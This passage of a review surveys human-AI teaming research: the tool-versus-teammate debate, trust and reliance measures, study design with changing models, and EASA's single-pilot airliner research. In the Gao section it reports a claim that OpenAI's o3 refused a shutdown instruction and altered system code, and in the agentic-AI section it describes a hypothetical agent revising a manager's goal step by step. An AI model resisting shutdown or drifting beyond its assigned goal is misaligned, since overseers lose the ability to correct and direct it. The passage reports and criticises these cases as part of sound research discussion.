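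The argument about responsibility is stronger, since a machine cannot be held responsible for an accident, but nobody in this dispute has shown that calling AI a teammate causes the problem. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) presents unclear responsibility and automation bias as implications of the teammate metaphor but measures neither. Tools can produce the same failures. For example, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* followed its navigation system off course for a day, although nobody had called the system a teammate.

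What designers call an AI system may also have little effect on how users see it. McCarthy cites 1990s research by Reeves and Nass, who found that people respond politely even to very basic computer interfaces. He concludes that designers should assume users will see an AI system as a teammate regardless. A supporter of the tool view could accept this evidence and conclude that designers should avoid further encouraging users to see AI that way.

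In an exchange in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a correspondent named Shah broadly agrees with Shneiderman and accepts that AI is a kind of tool. But Shah thinks "just a tool" understates what is at stake because AI, unlike a hammer, can change what its users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn. Shah prefers the word "supertool". The note's author suggests an interface in which the user makes a request in ordinary language and then refines it on a control panel, so that the options stay visible.

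### What makes joint activity work

The third camp uses the idea of the joint cognitive system, which McCarthy traces past Hollnagel and Woods's book to work that Woods published in 1985. Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan, monitor and change its actions. People and some machines fit this definition, which does not imply that the machines have experiences or understand anything as a person does. Woods thought that a person and a machine whose expertise partly overlapped could do better together than either could alone.

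In *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), Christoffersen and Woods set out two requirements. The first, observability, is that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The second, directability, is that users can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with how people act together. They enter into a mostly unspoken agreement, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. Each person intends to work with the others, gives up some short-term aims for the common ones, repairs misunderstandings and gives notice before dropping out. The participants must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they need common ground, which is their shared knowledge and assumptions.

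Common ground takes effort to maintain. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The display did not show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure that person had seen it.

Klein and colleagues derived ten things that a machine would have to do to be a team player:

1. Enter into a Basic Compact, which includes giving notice when it can no longer do its part.
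2. Keep track of what the other participants intend and whether they are in difficulty.
3. Behave predictably, and predict what its teammates will do.
4. Accept direction, for example through limits that people can change while it is running.
5. Make its state, intentions and capacities obvious.
6. Interpret the signals people give about their own state and intentions.
7. Negotiate over goals when the situation changes.
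8. Plan together with people and treat every plan as provisional.
9. Help direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages.
10. Keep down the time and effort that coordination costs.

Some of these requirements conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits is more responsive to that person but harder to predict, and the operator may give up trying to adapt to it. Warnings are also difficult to time. An autopilot compensating for ice on one wing should warn the crew when it is approaching its limits. With a fixed alarm threshold, the warning usually comes too early or too late, whereas a good human copilot would take account of what else was going on.

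Klein and colleagues thought that no current or prospective machine could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They suggested that machines might eventually join teams in the limited way that young children or novices can. They used mental terms such as "understand" and wanted people to think of the machine as an agent taking part in the activity, but they warned that people often go wrong when they infer a machine's reasoning from their own. Their list can serve equally well as a specification for a machine teammate or as reasons not to promise one, and Shneiderman cites it for the second purpose.

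This approach lets a designer use the list without first deciding whether the machine is a teammate or a tool, but it has fewer documented results. McCarthy, who favours analysing joint performance, admits that there are few measured cases of a person and a machine together outperforming either alone, and cites an early example from chemistry in which people were right about 66% of the time, the machine about 72% and the combination about 76%.

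### Equal partners with a human leader

The Zhejiang group tries to keep the idea of AI as a teammate while answering Shneiderman's objection. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that machines have become true collaborators and teammates. In the same paragraph, they call "teammate" a design metaphor and acknowledge that it risks people losing control. They propose human-led collaboration, in which an AI system may act on its own and even modify its operational goals, while people set the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions. They apply this rule even at the top of their six-level scale of AI capability, where the agent has emotions and a character.

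In their 2026 review, Gao and colleagues describe two kinds of leadership. People exercise vertical leadership by supervising the AI system and making the final decisions, while the AI system exercises transformational leadership by strengthening people's thinking and decisions. Responsibility for particular stages of the task moves between people and the AI system according to their strengths.

The group's claim that person and machine are cognitive equals does not rule out human leadership. A captain and a first officer may be equally good at judging the weather, and the captain still decides whether to land. But the captain can question the first officer and knows how the airline trained them both, and both will suffer if the first officer is wrong. A person who leads a much faster AI system is closer to Bainbridge's operator, who could not check the computer's decisions. Giving that person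 the final decision may settle whom to blame, but it doesn't make them able to lead. If responsibility also shifted back and forth during the task, investigators will first have to establish who held it when things went wrong.

Gao and colleagues argue against the tool view by citing a May 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 model had refused an instruction to shut down and had modified system code. They think the idea of AI as a tool fails once an algorithm disobeys in order to preserve itself. But a colleague who ignored an order to stop would be a poor teammate, and Shneiderman could reasonably call the same behaviour a dangerous defect in a tool. If the report is accurate, developers can't take directability for granted, whether they call AI a teammate or a tool.

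### Changing how the machine behaves

Designers learn more from experiments that vary the machine's behaviour than from arguments about what to call it. The National Academies describe one by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, in which two people and a software agent, the "synthetic teammate", controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent exchanged messages with the people in a restricted form of English. It did not anticipate what they needed to know, so they had to ask, and the wait delayed their work on each target. The people gradually adopted the agent's way of working, and coordination broke down across the crew. According to the National Academies, the same study found that a synthetic teammate could also model good coordination and subtly coach the others. In related work by Demir's group, cited by Gao, Xu and colleagues, mixed crews performed about as well as non-expert human crews but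 worse than expert ones.

This supports the teaming view in one respect, because the idea of anticipating a colleague's needs came from research on human teams and revealed a fault that a test of the agent's language would have missed. But a designer who thought of the agent as a tool could also fix that fault, by programming the agent to send the right information at the right moment.

In *Human Tool* (2026), Tang, Peng and colleagues reverse the usual division of labour by having the AI lead. Their system divides a task into steps and calls on the person, much as it would call on a piece of software, when a step requires judgement, private information or permission. They cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which working together tended to reduce performance on tasks where the AI alone did better than the person, and they suspect this is partly because people are left to organise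 the work.

Tang and colleagues compared AI-led and human-led work in a study of 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips within a budget and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one with the AI leading and one in the ordinary arrangement, where the person led and used the AI as needed. Both arrangements used GPT-4o, and the researchers balanced the order. They report better performance when the AI led, and lower perceived workload on the kind of task where AI has the advantage.

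The sample was small and the tasks carried little risk. Besides changing who led, the AI-led arrangement gave the system a questionnaire-based profile of each person's abilities and preferences, and guidelines for its calls that prescribed encouragement, humour and emoji. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from who led.

Tang and colleagues reverse the usual labels by calling the person a tool and instructing the AI to adopt the tone of a partner. They insist that "tool" describes only how the system coordinates the work and doesn't reduce the person's authority. But the AI decides which steps need the person's permission, so people can keep full authority over every decision that reaches them without ever hearing about the others.

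### Agents that revise their own goals

In both experiments, people worked on short tasks with goals set in advance. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical commentary without new data, considers AI agents that plan and revise long series of actions. It gives three reasons why such an agent is hard to work with. The agent works out its course of action as it goes, so nobody can inspect the whole of it beforehand. Its explanations can be fluent but rest on weak evidence. Its aims and limits may also change between sessions, for instance when a developer updates the model or the agent stores new memories of the user.

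Theories of shared awareness assume that team members who keep exchanging information will understand each other better over time. Lou and colleagues argue that with such an agent, these exchanges may instead amplify a divergence. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce a company's shipping costs, and both expect it to compare carriers. The agent finds that slower delivery would save more and starts to revise the promised delivery dates. It reports every step, and the manager understands and accepts each one. After a dozen reasonable updates, the project has a purpose that the manager never chose. The manager has lost control of the outcome even though both shared an accurate picture of the work throughout.

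An agent that revises its own goals poses problems for both the tool view and the teammate view. Shneiderman wants users to be able to preview a tool's actions, but they can't preview an action the agent has not yet generated. The teammate view has trouble because shared mental models help crews whose members stay recognisably the same, and because norms and accountability don't restrain software as they do human colleagues. Klein and colleagues warned in 2004 that adaptable machines might be less predictable, and an agent that can change its own goals makes that problem much worse.

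### What the choice of word changes

Researchers use "team" for such different arrangements that it is hard to say what the word adds. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases for papers on human-AI teams. Removing irrelevant and inaccessible papers left 252. They discarded 111 of these because they used "human-AI team" only when discussing the performance of a system containing people and AI, and did not describe the arrangement further. They ended with 53 experimental papers covering 54 studies.

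Hughes and Habli classified these studies by features that psychologists use to describe human teams, such as how much members depend on each other, who leads, how they communicate and how long the team lasts. They found five types, with labels ranging from "AI assistant" to "group equanimity". In one paper they discuss, a person and an AI use facial recognition to decide who may enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI carry out aerial reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer reliably between such different teams, and they provide a checklist for describing the team in future papers. Only one of the two researchers screened the papers, and the search missed similar arrangements that go by other names. Even so, before applying a result from one "human-AI team" to another, a researcher should check whether the members depend on each other in the same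 way.

When the choice between tool and teammate affects a design, it mainly affects who takes the initiative. For example, software that warns nurses when a patient's condition is getting worse could be designed either way. As a tool, it might show a ranked list that nurses can sort and adjust, and researchers would compare nurses using the list with nurses using ordinary charts. As a teammate, it would contact a nurse unprompted and hold back less urgent messages when she was busy. It would have to monitor her to do this, which raises privacy questions that the list does not. Researchers might then compare it with a human colleague and count how often it supplied information before she asked. A joint-systems researcher would accept either version and measure how well the whole ward coped as patients were added or the software failed.

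On other points the camps differ mostly in vocabulary. Shneiderman's previews, the National Academies' shared awareness and Woods's observability all require the machine to show what it is about to do. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Shneiderman's approach leaves room for the teammate metaphor if people keep final authority, and the National Academies already want a person in charge. New metaphors don't resolve the remaining disagreements. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick", arguing that the old dispute hides things practitioners need to know, but Shneiderman had already listed "sidekick" among the words that might mislead users.

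Researchers could test whether words like "teammate" mislead people. They could give two groups the same software and training, call the software a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and record how often each group accepts wrong advice and whom it blames afterwards. McCarthy recommends a questionnaire by Wynne and Lyons that measures how far users see a machine as a teammate, including whether they think it means well and has a mind. Researchers could use it to check whether the label had changed what people thought of the software before looking for any effect on how they used it.

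## How do you run a study when the machine keeps changing?

Researchers studying people and machines usually compare two conditions and attribute any difference in the results to the one thing they changed. With an AI system, other things change too. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because its output is normally partly random. The developer may replace the model halfway through the study. Participants also learn which requests the system handles badly, and reword or avoid them. Xu, Gao and Ge, who proposed the new paradigms, list uncertain and evolving machine behaviour among the field's new problems, and note that existing software tests take little account of it.

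Variation between outputs affects how much a study can prove. Suppose researchers test how well people spot errors in AI-written summaries by showing *k* different summaries to *n* people, one per person. If differences between people and differences between summaries simply add up, the variance of the average score is σ²(people)/*n* + σ²(summaries)/*k*. With 100 people and a standard deviation of 10 points for both, the standard error is about 10 points if everyone reads the same summary and about 1.4 if everyone reads a different one. Recruiting more people barely helps in the first case, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of summary.

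Replacing the model during a study can confound the comparison between conditions. If a team tests an assistant without explanations in March and with them in April, and the developer updates the model on 1 April, nobody can tell which change made the difference. Running both conditions at the same time, with people randomly assigned, protects the comparison, although the result is then an average over two models. This design doesn't remove the habits that people formed with the old model.

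### Freezing the version

Researchers can use one version of the model throughout and report its exact name and date, its settings and the instructions they gave it. Tang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o both when the AI led the work and when the person did, so a difference between models cannot explain their result. But OpenAI released several dated versions under that name, so anyone repeating such a study needs the date too. Sticking to one version makes the comparison cleaner but can make the findings less relevant, since the public may be using another model by the time they are published. If the developer withdraws the old version, other researchers can reanalyse stored outputs but can't hold new conversations with it.

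Aviation regulators restrict changes to equipment in service as well as in tests. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves certain small jets for a single pilot. The approval applies to the cockpit equipment and layout that EASA evaluated, and significant changes generally need the regulator's permission. An AI model that its developer updates at will would not fit this arrangement.

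### Scripting the machine's mistakes

Experimenters can gain more control by taking the AI out of the experiment. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person simulates the machine. In a scripted study, software gives prepared responses, with errors at chosen moments. Every participant then sees the same errors, and a team can try out a machine before it is built.

Researchers can script a human partner's failure in the same way. In their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) cite a 1971 study by Harper and colleagues, who simulated subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot is impaired without obviously collapsing. Detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, averaging about 90 seconds. Waiting for real cases would have taken years and put passengers at risk. These times also provide a benchmark for any device meant to monitor a lone pilot.

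However, the script contains only what its writer thought of. A hidden person may understand requests that a real AI system could not handle, and a prepared error may be easier to notice than the errors a model actually makes. Someone who meets three errors in half an hour will also probably watch more closely than someone who meets one a month. A scripted study can therefore show how people respond to a particular failure, but it provides little evidence of how often they will face it or how alert they will be when they do.

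### High-fidelity simulators

A flight simulator reproduces much more of the job. EASA commissioned research from the Dutch and German aerospace centres on letting one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. The researchers studied sleepiness and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal and abnormal operations in an A350 simulator. Crews could deal with fires and system failures without danger, and the researchers could ask them about fatigue and workload during a realistic shift.

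The engine-fire test shows how much depends on the scenario. Rutten and colleagues report that crews handled the fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a period of solo flying. But something else had interrupted the solo period, and when the fire started the resting pilot was already in the cockpit, though awake for less than three minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how crews would handle a fire that begins while one pilot is asleep elsewhere in the aircraft.

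Crews also said they found it hard to resume working as a team after an interruption. The experimenters had given them no specific procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so providing one might remove some of the difficulty. The study had few participants. Manufacturers had also not disclosed the details of the support systems they planned to install, so the researchers tested a future way of working largely without the equipment meant to make it safe.

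### Following people at work

Some effects, such as skill loss and dependence on AI, may take months or years to develop, which is too long for a simulator study. Field studies can follow people for that long under real working conditions, but the work may change before the study ends. For example, Rutten and colleagues cite a study of 2,630 Dutch airline pilots that found no increased risk of blood clots. Those pilots could get up and stretch their legs, but a pilot alone at the controls would have to stay strapped in, and nobody has studied the effect of that.

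An employer introducing a new AI model could make the change part of the study by giving the model to randomly chosen departments first and the rest later. Researchers could then compare the old and new versions over the same weeks, recording which one each person used. This would separate the effect of the update from the effect of time better than a before-and-after comparison. However, researchers would have less control than in a laboratory, and staff who moved between departments might carry new habits with them.

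### Can a language model replace the participants?

Recruiting human participants is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. They give the model a description of a person, and it answers as that person might. Researchers and companies have applied or promoted this approach for user testing, opinion surveys, data labelling and computational social science.

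Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that models both misportray and flatten groups. A model misportrays a group if, for example, its answers as a blind user resemble what sighted people imagine a blind user would say. It flattens the group if its answers vary less than those of real members. Each fault needs its own check, because a model could get the average answer right and still leave out the minority who would find a product unusable. The researchers add that prompting a model with an identity can treat that identity as if it determined what the person thinks, and they urge caution wherever participants' identities matter to the task.

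The argument for simulated participants is mainly about cost, and it is strongest when they supplement real ones. A team could use a model to find confusing questions in a survey before paying anyone to answer it, or to rehearse an interview about a distressing event. Defenders can also fairly point out that ordinary samples are often unrepresentative, since many studies recruit whoever is easiest to reach. To show that a model represents the missing people any better, researchers would still have to compare its answers with those of real members of the group on the same task.

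Using simulated participants to study AI adds a second changing machine to the experiment, because even a successful comparison would apply to only one version of one model. Much of human factors research also concerns people's bodies, not just their opinions. A language model can describe feeling groggy after a nap, but researchers can't use it to measure how long a person takes to recover.

### Getting findings into products

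Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, try to connect research of this kind to developers' daily work. They found more than 200 publications on human-centred AI since 2018 and kept 125. From these they built a five-part framework: a hierarchy of requirements, a catalogue of methods, a development process, advice on collaboration between disciplines, and the three new paradigms for choosing how wide a system to study.

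The hierarchy is the most practical part. It starts with the broad goal of enhancing human abilities and moves through eight principles, such as transparency, human control and accountability, to guidelines for a particular field and then to measurable requirements for a product. For an automated car, the principle of human control might lead to a guideline that the driver can override the car's suggestions, which a team could turn into a requirement that a certain share of drivers can cancel a lane change within two seconds. An experiment can test that requirement, unlike the principle, which almost any product could claim to satisfy.

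Their process combines human-centred design, in which designers repeatedly build prototypes and test them with users, with the usual stages of AI development. People with human factors training take part from the start, when the team defines the problem, whereas companies often call them in after fixing the requirements. After release, the team monitors the system's behaviour and collects users' feedback. This suits a machine that keeps changing, but each team still has to decide how large a change in behaviour should require retesting.

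Xu, Gao and Dainoff applied the framework to one case, a car that shares control with its driver. They reviewed published work, consulted industry experts and drew up high-level requirements, which they were still checking with other interested parties. They describe the framework as conceptual. The case shows that a team can use it to generate requirements, but not that the resulting car would be safer than one designed another way.

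*Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (Winby, 2025) presents a companion model for assessing and improving a company's capacity for human-centred AI. Gao and colleagues describe five stages, in which a company acquires a basic understanding, runs pilot projects, sets standard processes, applies them systematically and keeps improving them. Each stage has its own capability requirements and measures. A high rating shows that a company has good procedures, but researchers would need to compare accidents or users' performance across companies to find out whether those procedures help.

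Formal standards overlap with this work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard on human-centred design processes within organisations (ISO 9241-220) in 2019 and one on the life cycle of AI systems (ISO/IEC 5338) in 2023. Xu, Gao and Dainoff draw on both for their process. In 2017 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, issued version 2 of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, which puts human well-being first in the design of autonomous systems. Such documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Aviation rules are much stricter, and an airline can't remove a pilot just because its own design process approved the idea.

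### Flying an airliner with one pilot

Large airliners carry at least two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed that highly automated cockpits could let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Full single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. EASA's test for either is whether the flight would be at least as safe as with two pilots.

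Pilots found cruising alone tiring even though they weren't busy. In the A320 experiment, pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored, yet 80% of crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. With two people in the cockpit, each can notice the other drifting off. In an online survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so the figure probably includes ordinary tiredness, which also matters when nobody else is awake.

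A monitoring device would have to match the colleague's time of about 90 seconds. Cameras can track blinking and eyelid closure, but Rutten and colleagues question whether they work reliably in all lighting or when the pilot wears sunglasses. They also expect pilots to reject sensors attached to the body. Software could check for illogical control inputs, but a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for long stretches of a cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would be too slow for a sudden emergency and impossible on a cargo flight without cabin crew.

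The second pilot also catches mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency in the A350, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers knew of no system that could check every decision.

Waking the other pilot does not immediately solve the problem either. Earlier studies found that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment found no effect on performance, but many pilots had trouble keeping to a fixed recovery period before returning to work. The hardest case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act sensibly for only 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask within that time. The pilot flying may also need the toilet before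 the other is fit to take over.

In full single-pilot flight, an operator at a ground station could take over some of the missing pilot's work. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck think giving every flight its own operator would bring no benefit over keeping two pilots on board, and would make communication harder. The saving comes from one operator watching several flights and helping when needed. But that operator would have long quiet periods followed by sudden demands, would have to quickly understand an aircraft they had not been flying, and might have two aircraft needing help at once. The radio link must also be reliable and secure against attack. Published proposals have not specified the station's design or set out the operator's training in detail.

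Europe already permits single-pilot flights in some small aircraft, but small aircraft are held to a lower safety standard, partly because they carry fewer people. To extend the practice to airliners, EASA, the European regulator, would have to change the rule on minimum crew. The manufacturer would then have to show that one person can manage the flight path, navigation, communication, aircraft systems and command decisions in every phase of flight. EU data-protection law also limits the use of the personal data that a monitoring device would collect.

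Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American records of pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot was needed in 51 cases and recovered the aircraft safely each time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second pilot, because the aircraft and operations differed in other ways and the records predate modern automatic landing systems for small aircraft.

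### The Zhejiang proposal and EASA's answer

The Zhejiang group's design principles for single-pilot airliners draw on a review by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Human factors engineering research on single pilot operations for large commercial aircraft*. The pilot, the on-board system and the ground station would share responsibility and pass tasks to one another as conditions changed. Gao and colleagues add that the system should be transparent and combine conventional automation with more autonomous functions. They also include air traffic control in the collaboration, and want training, regulation and public acceptance to develop along with the equipment.

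These proposals address the right problems, but in more general terms than the difficulties EASA's researchers found. "Shared situation awareness" doesn't settle how the cockpit would detect a slightly confused pilot, or how a ground operator would catch up with events in time. The group's insistence on the pilot's final control is especially hard to apply here. The aircraft must stop an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls, but if the monitoring device is wrong, the same function locks out a healthy pilot. A designer therefore has to decide how strong the evidence of incapacitation must be before the machine overrides the pilot, and a general commitment to human authority doesn't supply that threshold.

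Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck raise the further difficulty that an airliner that must cope with the loss of its only pilot needs to be able to fly and land itself. The pilot would then mostly monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations. Bainbridge described a similar job in 1983, but this pilot would have no colleague in the cockpit.

In 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety for solo cruising "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, cross-checking and physiological needs as the main concerns. The contractors' separate study of full single-pilot flight also found significant unresolved problems. The trade press reported the outcome in stronger terms. AINonline's headline (2025) was *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, and AFM.aero's was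 *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Under EASA's test, the failure to demonstrate equal safety is enough to keep the second pilot in the cockpit, but it does not prove that equal safety is impossible or amount to a permanent ban.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the contractors independently found several of the same hazards. According to AFM.aero, EASA set no timeline for changing the rules and said single-pilot operations were not foreseeable in the next decade.

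EASA now plans to concentrate on advanced cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots. It leaves open the possibility that a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, could eventually support new ways of flying. The technology would first have to prove beneficial in normal two-pilot service. During that service, researchers could count how often the second pilot catches something the system missed, without removing that pilot. They still couldn't directly observe how a pilot behaves after hours alone in the cockpit, because the second pilot would be there.

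## How is trust in AI measured?

If airlines put a Smart Cockpit into two-pilot service, researchers will want to know whether crews trust it as much as they should. They can ask the pilots, watch what they do with its advice, or record where they look and how their bodies respond. These methods can give different results because trust is an attitude, while watching what pilots do measures reliance, which is a behaviour.

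### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Some statements concern confidence and reliability, others suspicion and deception. Twelve ratings are too many to collect every few minutes, so researchers also use shorter forms. For example, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measures trust in AI with three items that it credits to Jian and colleagues.

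Other teams wrote their own questions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to rate four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89. A value this high means the four ratings have something in common, but that could partly be a general liking for new technology. The statement about best interests concerns the system's intentions, which a questionnaire about reliability would leave out. Two studies that both report "trust" can therefore have measured somewhat different beliefs.

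A single rating at the end of a session also doesn't show how trust varied during it. One doctor might rate an AI system 5 out of 7 after trusting it moderately on every case. Another might give it the same rating after trusting it fully when it was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. The two doctors' patients would fare very differently despite the identical ratings.

### Following, checking and taking over

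The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's. It can overstate reliance because it includes decisions the person would have made without the AI. Researchers therefore often ask for one answer before showing the AI's advice and another afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times people changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times they had first disagreed with it.

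For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a graded measure, the weight of advice, which researchers usually calculate as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a dispatcher expects a delivery to take 40 minutes and the AI predicts 60, their estimates differ by 20 minutes. If the dispatcher then settles on 55, a shift of 15 minutes, the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the dispatcher ignored the advice, and 1 means the dispatcher adopted it completely. The weight doesn't measure whether following the advice was wise.

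Researchers can also record whether people check advice before acting on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use the AI's explanation and the underlying evidence when making a decision. Those who used the explanations more reported relying on the system more, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less, a difference that would have been missed if both had been counted as "checking".

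Researchers can watch whether people take over from a machine that acts by itself. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car run into an object on the road. They may have trusted the car too much, but they may also have been distracted or reacted too slowly.

### Gaze and signals from the body

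Questionnaires interrupt the work, and most journeys never require the driver to take over. Eye trackers and heart-rate monitors record continuously, so in principle they could measure trust throughout a journey. A driver who trusts the car may look at the road less often, and sudden doubt may raise the driver's heart rate.

These signals are hard to interpret. A driver's pulse may also quicken because the traffic is dangerous or the task is difficult, and a driver may watch the road out of distrust or habit. Researchers can tell more from gaze about whether someone is checking the machine than about what they believe about it. Before using any such signal to measure trust, researchers would have to show that it changes with trust when danger and workload stay the same. Gao and colleagues list accurate recognition of trust from brain signals, eye movements and other bodily signals as one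 of the capabilities the field still has to develop.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

A pilot may fly by hand despite trusting the autopilot, and people may rely on an adviser they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who doubts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Someone who accepts advice they agree with may be showing confidence in their own opinion more than trust in the machine.

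What people report and what they do are only moderately related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of how much they relied on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so one measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). The ratings' correlation with using the AI's explanations was 0.26, which accounts for about 7%. One might have expected a closer match, since the ratings were about reliance itself.

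Part of the gap may be noise. If each person makes only a few decisions, chance strongly affects how often they follow the advice, which lowers the correlation even if attitudes matter a great deal. But researchers who want to know whether people follow advice still have to observe them, because a questionnaire that correlates this weakly with behavior is a poor substitute.

### Two scores for appropriate reliance

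Counting how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. Schemmer and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, have people decide, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They look only at cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and calculate two scores:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong adopts the AI's correct advice.
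- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was right rejects the AI's wrong advice.

They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI.

Suppose a doctor looks at 100 X-rays and decides whether each shows a fracture. The doctor then sees an AI system's answer for each one and decides again.

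| Who was right at first | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | Keeps the answer | 58 |
| Only the AI | 22 | Accepts the advice in 15 | 15 |
| Only the doctor | 12 | Resists the advice in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **79** |

The doctor's relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 22, or 0.68, and relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50. Alone, the doctor would have been right in 58 + 12 = 70 cases and the AI in 58 + 22 = 80, while together they are right in 79.

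The advice helped the doctor overall, correcting 15 wrong answers and causing six new errors. But the doctor also overrode the AI 13 times, wrongly in seven cases and rightly in six, so using the AI's answers alone would have got one more X-ray right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone, and this doctor falls just short. To meet this standard with the same resistance to wrong advice, the doctor would have to accept correct advice in at least 17 of the 22 cases, instead of 15.

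Simpler measures produce different results for the same doctor. The AI was right in 80 cases, and the doctor's final answer matched it in 73 of them, or 91%. This is much higher than 0.68 because it includes the 58 cases in which the doctor already had the right answer. The AI was wrong in 20 cases, and the doctor's final answer matched it in 14 of them, or 70%, but in eight of those the doctor had already made the same mistake.

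The switch fraction can also mislead because it counts switches to correct and wrong advice alike. This doctor switched to the AI's answer in 21 of the 34 cases of disagreement. A colleague who accepted all 12 wrong answers and only nine of the 22 correct ones would also have switched 21 times, but would have finished with 67 right answers.

A person can't always earn two high scores, however careful they are. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. When all the AI's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better on average than the person, and never to follow it if it is worse. In the X-ray example, the doctor would get a better result by always following the AI than by using their own judgement, but would score zero for self-reliance.

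### What the scores reveal and where they fail

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI adviser classified each review, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Self-reliance was about 70% in both groups. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was also almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. The researchers would have concluded from the questionnaire alone that highlighting made no difference.

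The adviser was right about 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong, because they needed enough errors to calculate a self-reliance score. Even so, each participant saw only eight wrong verdicts and had initially been right about only some of those reviews, so individual scores are based on very few cases. The X-ray example has the same weakness. With 12 cases, a score of 0.50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.25 to 0.75.

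A study needs to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because the two scores can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people accepted correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

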